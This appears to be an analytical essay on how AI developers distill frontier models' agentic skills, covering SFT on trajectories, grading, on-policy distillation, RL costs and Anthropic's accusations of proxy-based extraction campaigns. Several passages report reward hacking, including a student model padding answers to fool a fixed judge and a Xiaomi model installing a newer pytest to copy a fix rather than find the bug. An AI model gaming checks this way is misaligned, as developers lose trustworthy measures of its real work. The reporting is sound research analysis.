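| Average | 22.8 | 44.8 |

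The average nearly doubled, and some of the largest gains were in medicine and finance, which the training tasks didn't cover. The student must have learned some general habits of working as an agent. But part of the gain may have come from just learning to use the test's tools. Scores below 10% suggest that the untrained model struggled to use them at all, and almost any competent demonstrations would have helped with that.

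Two other models trained from Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning alone, on about 4,500 examples each, averaged 26.9% and 26.7%. The comparison is hard to reconcile with a strong version of premise 3, in which long trajectories transfer little skill. But the amounts of data and compute differed too much to show that imitation is the better method.

More trajectories helped only while the tasks remained varied. When Raoof and colleagues generated more attempts at the same tasks, performance levelled off between about 32,000 and 100,000 trajectories, but it kept improving when they had a model rewrite some of the tasks into new variants. Models trained on 10,000 trajectories from the best and worst of 95 task sources scored about 30 points apart on a sample of SWE-bench Verified. A follower that buys attempts from a rival still has to supply the tasks, and Lambert's August 2026 article says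 that finding good prompts is often the hardest part of building an SFT set.

### The strongest agent was the worst teacher

Raoof and colleagues also compared five teachers by training an 8B Qwen model on 10,000 trajectories from each. They tested the students on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and TBLite, an easier set of command-line tasks.

| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified-100 | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
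|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 |
| GLM-5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the only closed teacher, scored highest of the five teachers on these benchmarks but produced the worst student on all three. This is the clearest example so far of Lambert's point about strong teachers. The experiment doesn't show why this happened, but one likely reason is that OpenAI hides the model's reasoning. Its student was therefore trained on actions with little explanation, while the open models' trajectories can include their full reasoning. Another possibility is that a very capable agent solves problems too directly. Raoof and colleagues got better students when they kept only trajectories with at least five turns, even with the total number of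 tokens held equal.

The student of GPT-5.3-Codex still improved a great deal, gaining about 16 points on the software tasks, roughly 70% of what GLM-4.7's student gained. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it gained only about a third as much as GLM-4.7's student. A closed agent's visible work therefore seems more useful than GPT-5.4 mini's answers were, at least to a student that starts with almost no skill as an agent. A student that started with more skill would probably gain less.

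### What reinforcement learning added

Raoof and colleagues first trained an 8B student with SFT on 10,000 of GLM-4.7's bug-fixing trajectories, after which it scored 23.7% on the SWE-bench sample and 6.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They then used reinforcement learning on about 5,000 short programming problems, which raised the scores to 35.7% and 13.5%. The run took 46 hours on 24 older A100 chips.

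Reinforcement learning failed without the cold start. The untrained model's score fell from 5.3% to 1.0% on the SWE-bench sample and barely changed on Terminal-Bench 2.0, presumably because the model succeeded too rarely to learn from its attempts. The teacher's trajectories were therefore more useful than the SFT score alone suggests, much as distilled reasoning was in the maths experiments.

Adding a short run of reinforcement learning also reduced the number of trajectories needed to reach a similar average score. Across all seven benchmarks, a student trained on 10,000 trajectories with reinforcement learning averaged 27.9%, and one trained on 100,000 trajectories without it averaged 27.4%. The student with reinforcement learning was better at command-line work, but the other was better at fixing software (38.9% against 31.9% on the full SWE-bench Verified).

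Each training problem required writing a single Python function, without searching through a project or editing several files. The student still learned to replace long loops of thinking and searching with a shorter routine of exploring, making a fix and submitting it. Because it practised on its own attempts, it could learn to avoid its own bad habits, which a teacher's trajectories can't target. The choice of problems also mattered. Of eight sets of problems, the best raised the average score on the three development benchmarks from 15.1% to 21.7%, while several others raised it by less than a point and one lowered it.

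Premise 3 is therefore too strong as stated. Small open models gain a lot from imitating agents, and corrections or reinforcement learning reduce the compounding errors that remain. These experiments can't show whether the same holds when a follower's best model copies a frontier agent over hundreds or thousands of steps, where small differences in reliability matter most.

### Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese companies

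Followers evidently think such trajectories are worth having. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges, in breach of the company's terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
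|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks; grading against rubrics; replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; agents that operate a computer; computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding; tool use and orchestration |

The companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services that resell access, spread traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction with unrelated customers' requests to make it harder to detect. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence, and in some cases other firms had seen the same activity. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to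 specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff.

DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and also used Claude as a grader. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different kinds and later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax, which accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges, was still collecting data when Anthropic noticed. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

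Other American companies have made similar complaints. In the same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

Anthropic says all three campaigns targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. Its list of DeepSeek's targets includes neither tool use nor coding, but DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. The other two companies concentrated on agents, and MiniMax seems to have wanted little else. Demand for Claude's work as an agent was therefore strong, and MiniMax's quick switch suggests that it wanted the newest version. However, 24 hours is too short to train a model on the new data and measure the result. MiniMax only expected the newer model to be a better teacher, and Raoof and colleagues' results show that such expectations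 can be wrong.

### How much data the companies may have collected

Lambert reached his estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens in Interconnects by multiplying Moonshot and MiniMax's roughly 16.4 million exchanges by 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. Public SFT datasets are far smaller. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* puts Tülu 3 (2024) at about 500 million tokens and OpenThoughts 3 (2025) at about 10 billion.

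The estimate depends heavily on what an exchange is, which Anthropic doesn't define. If an exchange is a single request to the model, a bug fix with 50 steps counts as 50 exchanges, and 16.4 million exchanges make about 330,000 trajectories. That is still more than three times as many as Raoof and colleagues used. But an agent's software usually resends the conversation history with each request, so most of the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens could be repeats. If Claude wrote 1,000 new tokens per request, the total would be about 16 billion, slightly less than Olmo 3's SFT set.

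Even the lower figure is a useful amount of data. Lambert thought the amounts Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He also thought Claude's agentic behaviour was unusually valuable to copy at the time because no other model quite matched it, though he expected that advantage to shrink within months. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, and doubted that distillation was crucial to any of the three companies' post-training.

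Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. It uses this claim to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, which it already supported. But it gives no evidence of how much the companies benefited. It doesn't say how many of the exchanges became training data, and it may not know. Some may have supplied tasks for reinforcement learning rather than trajectories to imitate, and Anthropic names supplying such tasks as another purpose of these campaigns.

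To measure how much Claude's trajectories help, MiniMax would have to train one model on them and another on the same number from an open model such as GLM or Kimi, then compare the two after reinforcement learning. If Claude were as poor a teacher as GPT-5.3-Codex was in Raoof's experiment, the model trained on the open model's trajectories could perform better.

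## Frontier models as graders, task writers and teachers inside a follower's training

A follower can use a rival's model for more than recorded trajectories. Lambert's argument that reinforcement learning makes distillation harder depends on a model having to learn from its own attempts, which is called on-policy training. But training also requires writing the tasks, scoring the attempts and, ideally, pointing out where an attempt went wrong. A frontier model could do all three while the follower's own model generates every attempt. If that works well, on-policy training is much less of a barrier to distillation than it seems.

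Followers have at least tried using frontier models as graders and task writers. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers as a reward model for reinforcement learning, and that campaigns like DeepSeek's sometimes aim to generate tens of thousands of training tasks.

### Writing tasks and environments

A frontier model can make a coding task by taking a working project, inserting a bug, describing the symptoms and writing tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. The follower can then train its own model on the task, on its own machines, without contacting the rival's model. Hiding the rival model's reasoning does not prevent this, because the whole task is in the visible output.

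The tasks are also cheap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists its most capable generally available model at $40 per million output tokens. If each task takes 50,000 output tokens to write and test, 10,000 tasks cost $20,000, plus a smaller amount for input tokens. The follower pays for each task once and can use it for hundreds of attempts.

Chinese developers have had a particular reason to want this. According to the newsletter Interconnect (not Lambert's Interconnects), China lacks a full-fledged industry of data vendors like Scale, Surge and Mercor, which supply American labs. That may be changing. Lambert said in *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with Florian Brand, that he was hearing of new data companies in China and of developers wanting to buy from them.

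Getting good tasks is harder than getting many. Lambert describes the main challenge in frontier data research as finding problems that are hard for current models and whose checkers can't be tricked. The follower can't rely on a frontier model to identify which tasks are hard for its own model, so it has to run its own model on each task and throw out those the model always or never solves. This selection matters, since the agent that Raoof and colleagues trained learned almost nothing from several of the problem sets they tried.

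A follower may not need a rival's model to write these tasks. Inserting a bug is easier than finding one, so the follower's own model can probably write many tasks that it can't yet solve. Using the rival's model saves labour and adds variety, but any skill the follower's model gains comes from its own practice.

### Grading attempts against a rubric

Tests can check code, but no simple program can check a summary of a drug trial. A developer can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "gives the number of patients" and "mentions the side effects that ended the trial early". A grading model reads each summary and marks which criteria it meets. If 16 summaries each meet between three and nine of ten criteria, those totals become the rewards, and GRPO uses them to update the model being trained, as it does with right and wrong answers in maths.

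A follower can use a frontier model as a grader even when the model's reasoning is hidden and its token probabilities are unavailable, because the follower needs only the grades. The grades transfer the frontier model's judgement of what good work is, but the student model still has to learn by trial and error how to produce it.

The student may also learn to get high scores from the grader without doing good work. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* when they trained a student against a fixed judge model. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than those it was meant to imitate. Their judge was small, and a frontier model should be harder to fool. But if the student finds a weakness in a rival's frontier model, the follower can't retrain that model to fix it.

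A cheaper arrangement is to use the frontier model only to help write the rubrics. *TAD* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes an existing method called ROPD that compares the teacher's answer with the student's, derives a rubric for that prompt from the differences, and scores the student's later outputs against it. A follower could do the scoring with its own model, and would then need the rival's model once per task instead of once per attempt.

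### The dispute between Thompson and Lambert

Ben Thompson raised the objection in his widely read technology newsletter, Stratechery, on 20 July 2026, a few days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* argues that distillation has become a bigger advantage in the past year because reinforcement learning matters more. Thompson wrote that instead of building environments from scratch, Chinese labs can "simply use frontier labs models as teachers", which lets them improve quickly at much lower cost.

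Lambert understood this to mean that Chinese labs were using Fable and GPT-5.6 to grade attempts during reinforcement learning. He replied in writing that graders are messy, that the gain would not be large, and that a Chinese lab couldn't afford to use Fable that way. In the podcast he added that a large run has millions of attempts (he recalled 20 to 40 million in a blog post by the American company Thinking Machines) and that the strongest models are slow enough to hold up training. He also said that a developer's own specialised grader might work just as well. Brand made a similar point about speed, saying that the grader should ideally run on the same chips as the training or very close to them.

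Lambert also pointed out that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have been used to train Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, though it could be used to train their successors.

Thompson and Lambert were partly arguing about different things. In his article, Thompson mentions environments and teachers but not grading, although Lambert was also responding to Thompson's comments on podcasts. If Thompson meant that followers use frontier models to write tasks, the $20,000 example shows that cost is a weak objection. If he meant grading, the cost depends on how many attempts the follower needs to grade.

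### What grading would cost

Suppose a follower has 10,000 tasks and its model attempts each one 16 times, averaging 20,000 tokens per attempt. One pass through the tasks produces 160,000 attempts to grade, totaling 3.2 billion tokens. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2. The table adds an assumed 2,000 output tokens per attempt, including the grader's hidden reasoning, and extends the calculation to the run sizes Lambert recalled.

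| | One pass | 20 million attempts | 40 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 3.2 billion | 400 billion | 800 billion |
| Cost of reading | $25,600 | $3.2 million | $6.4 million |
| Cost of writing | $12,800 | $1.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Total | $38,400 | $4.8 million | $9.6 million |

A single pass is easily affordable. A full run is expensive, but a large company could afford it. The $4.8 million cost is somewhat less than that of renting all the chips for DeepSeek-V3's full training, which would be about $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Long agent trajectories would cost more. Reading 20 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each would cost $16 million. Anthropic's discount for rereading text wouldn't help much, because every attempt is new.

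Access, speed and the option of using an open model as the grader therefore support Lambert's case better than money does. The follower has to get 20 million requests past a provider that is trying to block it, which is more than the 16 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together. It also has to wait for the answers, and although Fable 5.2 has a mode that is up to 2.5 times faster, that mode doubles the price. A follower with a strong open model can run its own grader instead. Even at the list price that Stratechery gives for Kimi K3 ($3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written), one pass would cost $14,400, and Moonshot can run K3 at cost.

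DeepSeek's reported 150,000 or so exchanges with Claude would not quite cover one pass in this example, even if all of them had been gradings, which they weren't. DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 attempts per step, so 150,000 gradings would have covered fewer than 300 steps. Lambert thinks DeepSeek probably used the exchanges to initialise an internal model or for a small experiment. Initialising a model would make sense, because 150,000 examples of Claude's grading could teach a smaller model to grade, and DeepSeek could then run that model as often as it liked.

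A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI says that six Chinese companies have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024. The phrase is vague, but if the total is in the billions, it would cover only a few passes of grading. The advisory calls distillation the core of these companies' AI strategy. That could be true if they used the tokens for SFT data or tasks, which require far fewer, but hardly if they used them for grading.

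### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation gives the student a score for each token it writes, while a single grade for an attempt of 20,000 tokens doesn't show which ones were mistakes. Thinking Machines' October 2025 article *On-Policy Distillation* compares three ways of training to learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. SFT is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is like having a teacher rate every move in your own games.

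Training takes four steps:

1. The student writes an attempt and records the probability it gave each token.
2. The teacher reads the attempt without writing anything. At each position, it calculates the probability that it would have given the student's token.
3. The developer subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's.
4. The student's weights change to make tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

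The score for token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is −3.9. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is +0.5. The objective is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

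which is the reverse KL divergence, averaged over the student's own attempts. Thinking Machines simplifies this by judging each token separately, ignoring its effect on later ones.

One of its examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. A 4B Qwen student treated it as arithmetic and answered wrongly. The 235B teacher gave its heaviest penalties to the tokens that started the mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from that reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have given the whole attempt a zero.

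### How much cheaper it is than reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines reproduces figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, which trained an 8B model by both methods after similar SFT.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's outputs | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

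On-policy distillation gave better results with a tenth of the compute. In its own version of the experiment, Thinking Machines started with an 8B Qwen model that scored 60% on AIME after SFT on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% by SFT alone would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether the developer already had the teacher's answers. That estimate assumes SFT would have kept improving the model at the same rate.

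Another experiment bears more directly on skills gained by reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines trained an 8B base model on maths by reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Its steps were also smaller and used shorter attempts, so the company estimates that reinforcement learning took 50 to 100 times as much compute.

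Its explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a strategy that works, and a student can learn the final strategy without repeating the search. These savings exclude the resources used to produce the teacher, so they help a follower copy a skill but don't make it easier to develop in the first place.

### Why closed models can't be used this way

The second step is impossible with the leading closed models. It requires the teacher's probabilities for text it did not generate, and most closed reasoning models return no probabilities at all.

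Even an API that returned the probability of the next token would be a poor substitute, because a follower would have to resend the student's attempt for every token, one token longer each time. A 20,000-token attempt would take 20,000 requests and about 200 million tokens of rereading. At Fable 5.2's lowest rate for text it has already processed ($0.20 per million tokens), that would cost about $40, compared with $0.16 to read the attempt once. A pass of 160,000 attempts would cost $6.4 million.

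Open weights still leave some obstacles to distillation. Chi and colleagues point out that the teacher's and student's probabilities are hard to compare when the two models split text into tokens differently, as Qwen and Llama models do.

### On-policy learning from text alone

Chi and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found a way to train a student on its own attempts using only a closed teacher's answers. They call it Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). A second model, the discriminator, starts as a copy of the student and learns to give the teacher's answers higher scores than the student's. For a teacher answer $y_T$ and a student answer $y_S$ to the same prompt, its loss is

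$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_T) - D(y_S)\big)$$

where $D$ is its score and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The student then trains by GRPO, with the discriminator's score as the reward. The discriminator keeps learning as the student improves, so the student can't exploit the same weakness for long. With this continual updating, training remained stable for thousands of steps, unlike the run with a fixed judge.

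GAD also avoids most of the cost of grading. Chi and colleagues collected 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat, one per prompt. In the main stage of training, the student made two passes through the prompts and generated eight answers to each prompt per pass, so the discriminator graded about 3.2 million answers without another call to OpenAI. For the largest student, the run took about 30 hours on 16 H100 chips.

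The table shows GPT-4o's average scores for the students' answers to 500 held-out chat prompts. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7.

| Student | Before | SFT on the same answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD beat SFT every time, and the 14B student slightly outscored its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. But that student was within 1.7 points of the teacher before any training, so the test distinguishes poorly between a small open model and one of OpenAI's. GAD also made the 14B student's answers about a third longer than the teacher's, and model judges often favour longer answers. Human raters also preferred GAD more than half the time in almost every comparison.

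The experiment used ordinary chat prompts with answers of at most 1,536 tokens. A discriminator can learn to recognize a good chat answer, but it may not be able to tell a correct proof from a subtly wrong one. The experiment shows that on-policy distillation can work without token probabilities, but it doesn't establish whether this method could transfer capabilities learned through reinforcement learning. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a successor to GAD, still describes SFT on the teacher's text as the standard method for closed models.

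A follower could also use its own model as the teacher. Hugging Face reports that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 partly by putting a hint into the model's context and using the hinted model's token probabilities to train the same model without the hint. In principle, a follower could use a rival's answer as the hint. It would then get a score for every token while buying only the rival's text, but its model would have to understand the answer well enough to use it.

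### Merging a developer's own specialists

Developers have full access to their own models, and many now routinely use them as teachers in on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning in one domain tends to erode skills in another, so developers train a specialist for each domain and then distill all the specialists into one model. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Xiaomi and Peking University, describes this procedure, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The specialists and the student all start from the same model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The student responds to each prompt, and the specialist for that prompt's domain scores every token of the response.

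They compared it with other ways of combining specialists in maths, instruction following and software engineering, using a 30B Qwen model. The percentages below are calculated from their benchmark scores, with the model's score after SFT as 0% and the specialist's score as 100%.

| Method | Maths | Instructions | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the specialists' attempts | 81% | 101% | 65% |
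| Reinforcement learning on all three domains together | 89% | 91% | 84% |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% |

The student recovered nearly all the gains that the specialists had made through reinforcement learning. It reached the software specialist's level after about 30,000 attempts, compared with about 150,000 in the specialist's own training. Xiaomi also used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. Distillation raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 67.8% to 73.4%, close to its specialist's 74.2%.

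*MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the other models made this way. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each, so many that the developer keeps one on the chips at a time and swaps the others in as needed. But *Open-MOPD* (2026) found that a 3B student recovered its specialists' skills very unevenly, even when every prompt went to the right teacher.

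SFT is the most relevant method in Ma and colleagues' table for a follower, because it needs only text. It recovered all of the gain in instruction following and most of the gain in maths, but only 65% in software. This fits the theory that imitation works less well on long tasks, though the result comes from one run with each method. Good tuning may narrow the difference, as *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned off-policy distillation matched the on-policy method.

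### A stronger teacher from elsewhere

Ma and colleagues replaced their maths specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much larger and better model whose weights they also had in full. This case complicates the conclusion that skills gained by reinforcement learning are easy to copy and that followers struggle only because providers restrict access.

| Maths teacher | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None (student after SFT) | 45.4 | 54.5 |
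| Its own specialist | 51.5 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.6 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, matching its 64 likeliest tokens | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The stronger teacher, Qwen3-235B, barely raised the student's score on one test and lowered it on the other. When the student had to match the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training collapsed after about 18 steps. Both models were from the Qwen3 family, but the researchers had put the student through its own supervised fine-tuning (SFT). At the start, the student diverged from Qwen3-235B by about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 from the specialist. Much of the student's output was text that Qwen3-235B would almost never produce, so training on the teacher's scores mostly taught the student what to avoid.

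Other studies found the same problem. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports that a student learned easily from a finance specialist trained by reinforcement learning but struggled to learn from tool-use and medical specialists trained by SFT, although all of them came from the same original model. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures the overlap between the teacher's and student's most likely next tokens, and notes that the teacher's scores are harder to use when the overlap is small. Thinking Machines also got slightly better results with an 8B Qwen3 teacher than with the 32B one.

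A short round of SFT on the teacher's outputs can make the student more like the teacher before on-policy distillation starts. Thinking Machines' 8B student learned quickly during on-policy distillation after a long round of SFT on data from a model similar to its teacher. So a follower with full access to a rival's model could probably overcome the difference in the models' origins with some extra training.

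Restricted access therefore explains much of the difficulty of copying these skills, but a follower that obtained a rival's token probabilities would not immediately get Xiaomi's results. The lack of access to a rival's full reasoning may matter more than the missing probabilities. Ma and colleagues' student models learned most of their specialists' skills from text alone, but that text included the full reasoning, which customers of Claude or GPT don't get.

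## Whether reinforcement learning is cheap once the method is known

A follower that can do its own reinforcement learning cheaply loses little when a rival hides its models' reasoning or blocks the follower's accounts. Premise 4 is that followers can't do it cheaply. Whether that is true depends heavily on which costs one counts, because the costs that developers publish usually cover only the final training run.

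### The case that it is cheap

Follower labs use a rival's outputs mostly in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The largest gains then come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains the model on its own answers. A rival's answers would be off-policy at this stage, so losing access to them wouldn't interrupt it.

A follower could also produce its own cold start instead of borrowing one. It can have its model attempt each problem many times, train on the correct attempts by SFT, and repeat this until the model succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to work. This wastes some compute. Alternatively, it can pay experts to write worked solutions, as American developers do through firms such as Surge and Mercor. China has plenty of people who could do this work. On this view, Chinese developers copy rivals' models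 because it is cheaper and less trouble than managing experts, and they would adapt if they had to stop.

R1-Zero is the best-known evidence. DeepSeek trained it using only problems, rules for scoring the answers and a template with an instruction to think before answering, with no examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps, close to the finished R1's 79.8%. Its base model had a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so it can't have learned to reason from o1's outputs. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek added a cold start to R1, which meant fine-tuning on examples of readable reasoning before reinforcement learning.

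The training was also cheap. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the SFT data and 41,000 for R1. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $294,000, about a twentieth of the cost of V3's full training.

Developers have published much more of the method since then. Ettinger and colleagues released enough for Olmo 3 that a follower can copy a whole working process. Researchers with small budgets have also had some success. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the cost of one small project, DeepScaleR, as 3,800 hours on older A100 chips, or about $4,500. But DeepScaleR started from a model distilled from R1, so it shows only that reinforcement learning can be cheap after distillation.

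Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a better test of whether a developer can do without other companies' outputs. The model has about a trillion parameters and learned to reason by reinforcement learning, with no reasoning traces to imitate. Microsoft AI also tried to remove AI-generated text from the pretraining data. The model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, and the company considers it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some reasoning traces probably remained in the data, because they are now common on the web. Microsoft is also not a typical follower, since it pretrained the model on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips.

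Xiaomi is closer to one. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the company spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has 1.02 trillion parameters, and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash. During this training, Pro's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software development tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. In Xiaomi's tests, the finished model scored 71.9, compared with 70.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

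If a few million dollars of reinforcement learning were enough to match those models, premise 4 would be false. But Pro's predecessor scored 19.0 on the same benchmark, so about 39 points of the improvement came before the reinforcement learning run started. By then, Xiaomi had mid-trained the model on a mixture that included agent trajectories and then given it a short round of SFT. If stronger models from other companies wrote many of those trajectories, distillation may have contributed more to the final score than the $2.6 million run did.

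A follower's own reinforcement learning seems able to add new skills, at least for agents. In the maths experiments of Yue and colleagues, base models overtook their RLVR versions when both had enough attempts. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that on tasks with many turns, the trained agents instead stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. This held for three training algorithms and several small models. So a follower may not need a rival's trajectories to get past what its base model can do.

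### What R1's price leaves out

The $294,000 doesn't include the base model, salaries, DeepSeek's earlier experiments with a smaller model of about 30 billion parameters, or the cost of finding problems with checkable answers. Maths competitions supply many such problems, but software engineering was harder to train on, so R1 improved less on it. From V3 to R1, scores rose from 39.2% to 79.8% on AIME 2024, a maths competition, but only from 42.0% to 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark. DeepSeek expected its next version to do better at software engineering, because it had used very little reinforcement learning data from that field to train R1.

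DeepSeek knew the method as well as anyone outside OpenAI and had enough chips to apply it. It still got only a small improvement in software engineering, because it lacked suitable tasks.

For an article on the market in such tasks, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build environments. Prices varied a lot, but several interviewees gave similar ranges.

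| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its checker | $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive use | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub to train V3.2. A follower that bought that many at $200 to $2,000 each would spend between $5 million and $49 million, or roughly 2 to 19 times what Xiaomi spent on Pro's reinforcement learning. It could spread that cost by reusing the tasks for later models.

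The leading labs' budgets are far larger. Barber and Denain cite a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026. These figures cover whole companies and many models, so they don't measure the cost of reproducing one skill.

### Why a good checker is expensive

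Writing a task is often easier than making it resistant to reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. The people Barber and Denain interviewed named this resistance as the most important sign of quality. Achieving it usually takes many rounds of revision.

In one of Xiaomi's examples, the model had to fix a bug in an old version of pytest, a testing tool. It installed a newer version that already contained the fix and read the source code. A model that copies the fix passes the tests and earns full reward. Training then makes it more likely to look for published fixes but does little to improve its ability to find bugs.

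To prevent this, Xiaomi removed later versions of each project's code, along with build logs, caches and other files that might contain the solution, and cut off network access. It then had another agent look for ways to cheat. The agent found many that Xiaomi had missed, so the company cleaned the environments and repeated the search until the agent found no more. During training, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts.

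The checks must also accept correct solutions. Where a task had a known fix, Xiaomi ran the task's tests eight times to confirm that they gave the same result. It also had a coding agent attempt each task four times and a second agent judge whether the test results matched the quality of the work. Tests that passed a wrong solution were probably incomplete, and tests that failed a correct one were probably too strict.

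A follower can copy this procedure from Xiaomi's paper, but it still has to apply it to its own tasks. A published procedure helps little with managing experts and controlling quality. One founder told Barber and Denain that this was the hard part and that finding experts was fairly easy.

### The experiments behind a recipe

A recipe gives the settings that worked, and finding those settings can cost more than using them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to develop and test a recipe called ScaleRL. The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Even at the $2 per hour that DeepSeek assumed for its H800 chips, the study would cost more than $800,000. It used newer GB200 chips, which cost more to rent.

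They needed so many experiments because small tests can pick the wrong method. They describe a model's average success rate $R_C$ after an amount of compute $C$ as

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_0$ is the success rate before training and $A$ is the ceiling that the method approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

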